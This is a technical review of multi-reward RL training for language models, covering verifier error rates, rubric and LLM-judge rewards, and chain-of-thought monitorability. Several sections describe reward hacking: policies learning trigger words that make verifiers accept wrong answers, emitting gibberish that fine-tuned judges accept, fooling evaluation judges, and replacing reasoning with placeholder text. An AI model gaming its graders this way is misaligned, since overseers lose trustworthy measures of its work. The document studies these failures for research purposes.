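A schedule shifts weight from one component to another as training proceeds. It is meant to let a continuous reward guide the policy early on and a hard reward refine it later. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) tested this on Qwen3-4B with GSM8K problems. The hard reward checked the answer and gave a small bonus for format. The continuous reward combined closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its text, signs of reasoning such as step markers, and consistency.

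One hybrid used only the continuous reward for the first 50 steps and only the hard reward from step 150. In between, the weight of the hard reward at step $t$ was

$$w_{\text{hard}}(t) = \frac{t - 50}{100}$$

and the continuous reward had the rest. The other hybrid made the same change in reverse. Final accuracy was 40% with the hard reward, 28% with the continuous reward and 33% with either hybrid.

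The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that the hybrids converged faster and more stably than both alternatives. The continuous reward had the highest stability score, 0.911, and the hybrid that ended on the hard reward had the lowest, 0.755. All four runs first reached their highest accuracy at step 4 or 5, before the schedules began to change the weights at step 50.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because they come from one run per reward and 100 test problems. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about seven points, so the gap between the hard reward and the hybrids could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides no evidence in favor of a schedule, but it is too small to rule out that one would help.

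Other methods adapt the weights to the policy's progress. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and reduce the weight of any component that the policy already satisfies:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the component's average score in the batch as a fraction of its range, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment. With $\gamma$ = 0.75, a length reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 11% of its weight, while an accuracy reward at 50% keeps 59%.

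In tests on models of three and seven billion parameters, this saturation-aware weighting was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting. In 10 of the 15, more responses exceeded the length limit than with GDPO, though never more than 1.7%. The method assumes that a component with a low score can still improve, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be false. If a faulty checker keeps a component's score low whatever the policy does, the component keeps most of its weight.

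*SAW* (2026) bases the weights on how much each component's scores vary. In its tool-calling run with ordinary GRPO, correctness levelled off quickly while the format score was still changing, so format is not always the easy goal. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed weights steer training towards the components that are easiest or most often rewarded. They instead give more weight to components that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving, and report better results than with fixed weights on structured reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended tasks.

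### Components that conflict or overlap

Under GDPO, a response that is one standard deviation above its group in correctness and one below in brevity gets a sum of zero if the weights are equal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, a method from Alibaba, regard this as a waste of training. Their strict filter drops any response that has a positive advantage on one component and a negative advantage on another. A milder filter keeps a response if

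$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_{i,k}\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_{i,k}\right|} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each question's update by the share of responses that remain.

In the earlier group of four, responses A, B and C each met one goal and missed the other. The strict filter would drop all three and keep only D, which met neither goal. The milder filter would do the same at any threshold above 0.27.

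*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtering discards useful responses. In its tool-calling experiments, between 23% and 27% of the discarded responses exactly matched the correct sequence of tool calls. Whether a response was discarded also depended on which other responses the policy sampled. In groups of four, replacing the other three responses changed the outcome in 9% of cases with two rewards and 16% with three.

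Their method keeps the filter but adds comparisons between pairs of responses. One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A, B and C each dominate D, so training can favour them over D without ranking the goals by importance. When Xu and colleagues ranked the pairs by total reward instead, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%.

Components can also overlap. If accuracy and format rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts what they have in common twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, remove the correlation between the normalised scores before applying the weights. This can turn a reward into a penalty. With two components of weights $a > b > 0$, it happens to the lighter one when their correlation exceeds

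$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In one maths experiment, the format reward was gated on correctness, so its correlation with accuracy was about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The policy had learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend the method for improving accuracy on new questions, and they suggest merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing.

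*CorrGRPO* (2026) uses correlations to set the size of the update. Adding it to GDPO can amount to multiplying every advantage by the same number, and the paper claims no general benefit from combining the two.

### Comparisons by other teams

Three of these teams reran GRPO and GDPO as baselines for their own methods, and two also reran GD2PO. The table gives scores out of 100 on test questions. Olaleye and colleagues' scores include partial credit.

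| Team | Policy | Rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olaleye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 47.9 | 47.4 | – |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3 | 39.7 | 44.6 | – |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4 | 51.9 | 51.6 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
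| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 2 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2 | 33.2 | 42.6 | 39.5 |

GDPO beat GRPO in five of the eight rows, but only two of its leads are large. When Olaleye and colleagues trained with three rewards on seven seeds, GRPO's scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, compared with 1.2 for GDPO, so GDPO may have helped mainly by preventing bad runs. With four rewards, GDPO reached a much higher training reward than GRPO but did no better on new questions. Only two seeds had test scores in that comparison. Xu and colleagues tested one run per setting on 597 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than most of the differences in their rows.

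GD2PO beat GDPO in three of the five rows where both appear, so its advantage is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also tested SAW, which scored 47.4% with an average of 855 tokens. Their own saturation-aware method scored 49.9% with 856 tokens, but that lead is about as large as the variation between seeds. GRPO scored only 33.2% with 834 tokens, so how the rewards were combined made a large difference to the score at nearly equal length. The untrained model scored 47.8% with 2,212 tokens.

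The results above for saturation-aware weighting and Pareto comparisons come only from the teams that proposed those methods. The experiments all used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the methods compare at the size of a leading model.

### Choosing weights, gates and a normalisation

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of normalising a single reward on Qwen3 models of four and eight billion parameters. On easy questions, the rewards within a group soon became nearly identical, and training was more stable and effective without dividing by the standard deviation. On hard questions, removing the division made little difference. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked better than dividing by the group's own.

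Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can hurt because small differences in reward are often mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates. The bound quadruples when the standard deviation halves and the noise stays the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with noisy scores from a reward model but made little difference with sparse, exact rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a far larger model than the others here, to forecast events. The division made the model's probabilities too extreme but didn't significantly change how often its top prediction was right.

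These results favour not dividing by the group's standard deviation when a component is noisy or nearly constant. GDPO only partly follows this advice, since it still divides each component by its standard deviation within the group. The tool-calling model trained without this division never learned the format, so a designer who leaves it out should first put the components on similar scales.

A weight also means something different under each method. In a plain sum that is not divided by the standard deviation, it sets the value of one point of raw reward. Under GDPO, it sets the value of one standard deviation within the group, so a component whose scores barely differ can still have its full weight. Weights tuned for one method will therefore not carry over to another. Under ordinary GRPO, even a very small weight does not reliably limit a component's influence when the other components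 are tied.

The evidence for gating a reward on correctness is strongest when the extra goal is easy to meet and worthless without a correct answer, as with brevity. A penalty for damaging files or leaking data should apply whether or not the answer is correct, because a failed attempt can do as much damage as a successful one.

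## How accurate the check must be, and what to do when no exact check exists

Gating on correctness, like rewarding correctness alone, depends on a verifier that recognises correct answers. A verifier can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses it rejects.

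### How errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap is 0.7, whereas a perfect verifier would leave a gap of 1. In general, the gap is

$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Suppose the policy is right 25% of the time, as in the primes example, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. The mean reward is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Correct responses average 0.525 above the mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect verifier these gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors shrink both by a factor of 0.7. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, here 0.447. In a large group, the update still favours correct answers but less strongly, with average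 advantages of +1.18 for correct responses and −0.39 for wrong ones, instead of +1.73 and −0.58.

If *J* is zero, right and wrong responses are equally likely to earn the reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. If *J* is negative, training favours wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues derived this for GRPO and predicted that random errors slow learning without changing its final result, as long as *J* is positive. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and reversing test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems.

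| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* predicted the direction of learning well. The runs lasted only two passes through the data, which is too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts that they would not. The policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, and a smaller *J* means a lower final accuracy.

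False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same *J*, and GRPO's normalisation may explain part of this. On a question that the policy answers correctly 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives rewards 3.8% of responses, while the one with only false positives rewards 74%. Rewards vary less with the false-negative verifier, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the differences between them more. In very large groups, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong responses would be 1.56 with the false-negative verifier and 0.68 with the false-positive one. Groups of eight offset much of this difference, because 73% of them would contain no rewarded responses with the false-negative verifier.

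### Why random errors are often tolerable

The best-known evidence that training tolerates reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that every correct response to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, *J* is 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. Training failed at 50%, where *J* is zero.

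The comparison probably understates the harm the errors did. The model started at about 5%, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 64.6% for what appears to be the same untrained model. Much of the climb from 5% may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Measured from 64.6%, exact rewards added about 11 points and noisy ones about 7, although the two teams' tests may differ in other ways. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding stock reasoning phrases without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as responses became too long to finish. Qwen2.5 models had also probably seen MATH-500 in training.

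Reversing a whole group at once is a mild kind of error. As Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out, it changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

This keeps its direction for any $p$ below one half. A group in which every response is wrong still provides no training signal, because all its rewards remain equal.

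If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If errors are independent across responses, a verifier with a 10% false-positive rate accepts at least one response in 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of the groups with no correct response. The hardest questions then produce many updates based only on noise.

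Plesner and colleagues compared these errors by training Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups left the final score almost unchanged, at 0.883 compared with 0.884 without errors. Reversing single responses lowered it to 0.863, and reversing single test results to 0.852. These last two scores come from two runs each, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, but they are still evidence against Lv and colleagues' claim that errors on single responses only slow convergence. Reversing whole groups at a 20% error rate lowered the score by less than one point on average, but the 95% interval includes a loss of almost three points.

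If a designer knows the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, subtracting the false-positive rate from the reward and dividing by *J* (1 minus the sum of the two rates) removes the bias. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an acceptance would count as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14, so correct responses would average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after normalisation. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, report that one such correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The method assumes that the verifier's errors are random among correct responses and random among wrong ones.

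### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Many real verifier errors depend on a feature of the response, such as its layout or a particular word. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and 5% of its responses contain a word that makes the verifier accept anything. If the word is equally common in right and wrong responses, the false-positive rate is 5% and *J* is 0.95. The mean reward is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.427. Responses with the word always pass, so they get an advantage of +1.78, while responses without it average −0.09.

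Writing one word is easier than solving the problem, so the policy learns to write it more often. Once every response contains the word, every wrong answer passes and *J* falls to zero. Random false positives do not have this effect, because they do not depend on anything the policy could repeat.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted such errors in an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers. The two models in the table scored 20.6% and 16.2% before training.

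| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

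The last two rows differ because of the behavior that accompanies each word. A policy that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly. Its accuracy stops improving because nearly every response earns the reward, so the advantages approach zero. The policy rewarded for "python" learned to write code it could not run and to invent the output, which made its answers wrong.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an exact verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, three of which are shown in the table.

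| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first phrase is a normal part of correct solutions, so training settled at a moderate level. The second led the policy to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The third was rarer and appeared with wrong answers, so it faded before the policy could gain reward from it.

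An error rate measured before training would not have predicted these results. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer verifier errors than accepting them on both sides, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to estimate consistently too high or too low. Using an exact verifier at every tenth step mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one at every second step.

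False negatives are usually easier to recover from, since a policy can learn to avoid whatever causes them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but they had also learned behaviour that the designer of such a verifier would not have wanted.

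A wrong answer key is a third case, because the error is in the question's key and a model cannot trigger or avoid it by changing the style of its answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as the key and found that average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The correction for random errors did not help, even with the true error rates.

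### How real verifiers fail

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on the output of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only about 86% of correct answers, and 78% on a harder dataset. They accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms.

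*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes of these mistaken rejections. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, which can be much larger than the false-negative rate. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, a checker with a 10% false-negative rate rejects 80 of them. If it also rejects all 200 wrong responses, 29% of its rejections (80 of 280) are mistaken.

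These mistakes matter most on hard questions, where a group may contain only one correct response. At one point in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker marked every response wrong for half of the questions, while language-model judges did so for only 35%. The checker's mistakes had therefore removed the training signal from 15% of the groups.

A language model can recheck the answers that a rule rejects. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and lengthened training by about a quarter. But in *JustRL*, the run with a more lenient verifier did worse.

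Software tests more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program should do. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Rewriting the tests does not easily fix this, because 61.9% of the stricter tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct patch.

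Weak tests do not always harm training, though. In another study in the synthesis, incomplete tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20 points. The policy did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed the tests, so the errors behaved like noise.

Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a *J* of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a *J* of 0.90. Both values are positive, but the judge's errors are also more likely to be ones that a policy can reproduce.

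Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognise correct answers, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of responses. After about 450 steps of reinforcement learning with this judge, the reward rose sharply while true accuracy fell. The policy had learned to produce isolated symbols and meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The same small model without the fine-tuning scored worse on the fixed responses, but the policy did not exploit it.

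A judge that gives its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning first, held up better. This design leaves less text that a misleading answer could influence. The judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from a stronger reference judge throughout training. This is one run, but it is sound to conclude that tests with deliberately misleading answers reveal weaknesses that accuracy on ordinary answers does not.

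Some apparent errors are disagreements about what the reward should measure. In the training runs of *Cliff* (2026), a judge that also considered the reasoning agreed with an answer checker on 85% to 90% of responses. In some of the other responses, the final answer was acceptable but the judge rejected the reasoning. The checker's acceptance of these responses is a false positive only if the designer wants the reward to measure reasoning as well as the answer.

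### How a rubric becomes a reward

Medical advice, essays and research plans have no answer key. A rubric replaces the single check with a list of criteria, each with a weight $w_k$. A judge marks criterion $k$ as met ($c_k = 1$) or not ($c_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a patient asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric gives 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting that the patient ask a pharmacist or doctor about an alternative, and 2 for using plain language.

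| Response | Warning (5) | Alternative (3) | Plain language (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 0.2 | −1.37 |

If the judge mistakenly credits D with the warning, D's reward rises to 0.7 and the group's mean rises from 0.6 to 0.725. Response A, which does contain the warning, then gets an advantage of −0.14, the same as D, so training mildly discourages a useful response that it would otherwise have encouraged.

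The *J* factor applies to each criterion separately. If a judge's errors on a criterion are random, meeting the criterion raises the expected score by $w_k J_k$ divided by the total weight. An important criterion that the judge recognises poorly therefore counts for less than the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi report that one weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. Its *J* was thus 0.83 in medicine and 0.76 in science, so a weight of 5 would act like a weight of 4.1 in medicine and 3.8 in science.

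### What happens when models train on rubrics and judges

Those averages again do not show what a policy learns to exploit. In the same study, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), the share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak medical judge. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, other judges comparing responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had satisfied the listed criteria at the expense of qualities that the rubric left out, and improving the judge cannot fix this.

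The quality of the rubric therefore matters as much as that of the judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with rubrics written with access to a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without one. In another experiment, incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while reversing the rubrics' criteria lowered them from 23.4 to 2.9. Gupta and Joshi compare this contrast to the difference between a small positive *J* and a negative one.

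A judge can also score a whole response without a list of criteria. Lv and colleagues trained reward models of different accuracy on human judgments of helpfulness, then used them to train Qwen-2.5-7B. The policy trained with an 85% accurate model was only slightly better than the one trained with a 75% accurate model, with a net lead of 4% in direct comparisons by GPT-4o. A 65% accurate model gave clearly worse results. Gupta and Joshi report that higher accuracy was needed for questions with reference answers, where judges at or below 81% accuracy made a policy worse than before training and judges at or above 92% improved it.

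These thresholds are not comparable, because accuracy depends on how hard the test cases are. Picking the better of two reasonable replies is harder than spotting a wrong number. Accuracy also changes during training. Pan and colleagues explain that a policy gradually produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

The most worrying results in the synthesis concern judges that seem to work. Policies exploited judges that did not reason before scoring, whatever the size of judge tested. Reasoning judges held up better as a training signal, but the resulting policy also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a public creative-writing test scored by a model. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence when both judges have the same weaknesses.

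Hacking can also take time to appear. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. Policies took longest to exploit the biases least related to the task, so a short trial could miss them.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some questions have a reference answer that a program cannot easily compare with a response. A method called VeriFree avoids the comparison. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for question $x$, and the reward is the probability that the policy would then write the reference answer $y^*$:

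$$r(z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If the policy gives 77 a probability of 0.6 after its reasoning about the primes question, the reward is 0.6. Sampling an answer and checking it would give a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.6. Gupta and Joshi note that the two rewards are equal in expectation when there is only one correct answer. The probability is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer is sampled. It can also differ between responses when every sampled answer would have been wrong, so fewer groups provide no learning signal.

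Long answers have a low probability even when each token is likely, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.04. A related method, RLPR, uses the average token probability instead, which here is 0.9. In human-labelled tests on general questions, RLPR's score ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for a rule-based one.

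Both methods still give too little credit to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "the drug thins the blood" and the policy's reasoning points towards "it is an anticoagulant", the policy may assign the reference a low probability. VeriFree thus replaces a judge's false positives with false negatives like those of an exact-match check. This is often an improvement, because exploitable false positives do much more damage, but it suits short factual answers far better than essays.

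When no reference answer is available, the most common answer in a group of samples from the policy can serve as the key. Early in training, this can work well even when most of the majority answers are wrong. In one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer usually differs from a wrong majority and so correctly earns nothing. The method becomes less reliable as the policy's answers to each question become more alike. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Checking a small share of answers independently can prevent much of this loss of accuracy.

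### Do rubrics vindicate explicit rewards?

Rubrics can seem to support the view that a reward should spell out the desired behaviour. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a warning matters more than plain language, and training then follows that decision. Pan and colleagues argue that in complex reasoning the path to a solution matters as much as the answer, and a rubric can include criteria for the path.

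*Rubric as Reward* offers some direct support for using checkable criteria. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on logic problems under five reward conditions. The full rubric had five criteria. Programs could check the answer, the validity of each step and the format, but use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning needed judgment. A rubric of checkable criteria gave the best accuracy, 51.8%, which was 6.6 points above the baseline. Keeping the criteria separate also worked better than merging the same checks into one composite score.

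The gain amounts to only 11 of the test's 166 problems, so it could be partly chance. The advantage of separate criteria also needs an explanation, because a plain weighted sum is the same number whether or not the designer lists its parts. The composite presumably combined the checks using different weights or gates, which would explain the advantage. Training improved the checkable criteria, but the unrewarded ones, which needed judgment, got worse.

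On the other reading, a rubric merely defines the outcome where no answer key exists. The ibuprofen rubric describes what a good reply contains, and the policy can use any reasoning to produce one. A rubric with the single criterion "the answer is 77" would be an ordinary accuracy reward. Gunjal and colleagues found that their rubrics worked better when the writers had a reference answer, which fits this reading.

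Whether a rubric describes the product or prescribes a method depends on its criteria. "Warns about bleeding" describes the product, while "considers two alternatives before deciding" prescribes a method. Most of the evidence for rubrics comes from tasks such as health advice, where the designer must define a good product, so it is weak evidence on whether to prescribe methods in mathematics, where an answer key exists. Even rubrics that describe only the product bring back the main difficulty of explicit rewards, which is that the designer has to think of everything that matters. The policy trained on Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics got worse in ways the rubrics did not list.

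## Whether rewarding answers produces reasoning that explains them

Rubrics can score what a response contains, but someone auditing a model also needs a chain of thought that explains the answer. Accuracy does not measure this, because a policy can be right even when its reasoning is too vague to follow or its answer was fixed before it wrote any reasoning. If the goal includes reasoning that people can check, accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose between the rival views of reward design.

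### Two measures

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure the two problems separately. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the policy's answer depends on the text before it. The researchers cut the chain of thought after $k$ tokens, make the policy answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

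$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose that on the primes question the policy gives 77 a probability of 0.1 for the first three quarters of its reasoning and 0.9 after that. With natural logarithms, the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.37, so the CIR is 0.75 × 0.37 = 0.28. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the CIR is 0, because the reasoning made no difference to the answer. But the measure undervalues checking. A policy that solves the problem in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest verifying the result has a CIR of only 0.04.

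Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another reader could get the answer from the reasoning text. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning, then ask GPT-4o-mini to derive it twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. The line "2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19" is sufficient, while "list the primes and add them" is not, because a reader without the question does not know where to stop. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a high score does not guarantee that every necessary step is there.

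### What accuracy rewards did to the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17, so the reward did not reliably improve the reasoning, though it did not usually make it worse. The final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

On one matrix puzzle, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up replacing its chain of thought with the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

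Many of these tasks may not need written reasoning. The researchers trained separate models to answer immediately, and on tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models scored about five points higher on average than the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. A low CIR can therefore mean that the policy learned to solve the puzzle without written reasoning, so the text it writes contributes little to the answer.

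Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The threshold is not sharp, because both measures also rose on the hardest level of a competition maths collection, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose there from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the idea that accuracy rewards improve the explanation when the policy can only succeed by working through the problem in writing.

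The starting model mattered too. Tasks that began with high scores tended to end with them, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. The team also took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning with the same reward. Fine-tuning on 64 examples raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Larger sets of examples generally led to higher accuracy as well.

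### Does the reasoning become easier to monitor?

Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested it mainly by adding hints to questions and having another model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. For example, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

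They used only accuracy and format rewards to train two models that could already reason. The table shows the changes in score, averaged over both models.

| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds mixed | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

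The first column uses the best score within the first 300 steps, so chance fluctuations inflate it and make later gains look smaller. The choice of training questions still clearly mattered. Adding instruction-following questions to the mixture raised the peak score of Qwen3-4B from 0.54 to 0.63 and that of a smaller DeepSeek model from 0.42 to 0.50. Higher accuracy did not consistently go with better monitorability.

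Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that answers relied more on the reasoning, so their result is compatible with the ReasoningGym experiments. A policy that attends more to the prompt may mention a hint more often, even if its answer depends no more on the rest of its reasoning.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

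If an outcome reward does not produce useful explanations, a designer can reward them directly. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added either SR or an approximate version of CIR to the outcome reward, with a weight of 1. Each addition raised both SR and CIR, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward also ended at similar accuracy, though they learned more slowly at first. The researchers did not run similar repeats with SR because of the cost of calling the outside model.

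A rise in the rewarded measure is weak evidence, because the policy may have learned to exploit it. The rise in the unrewarded measure is more convincing. Because a policy could raise its ordinary SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also devised a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question from the reasoning. The stricter score improved as well.

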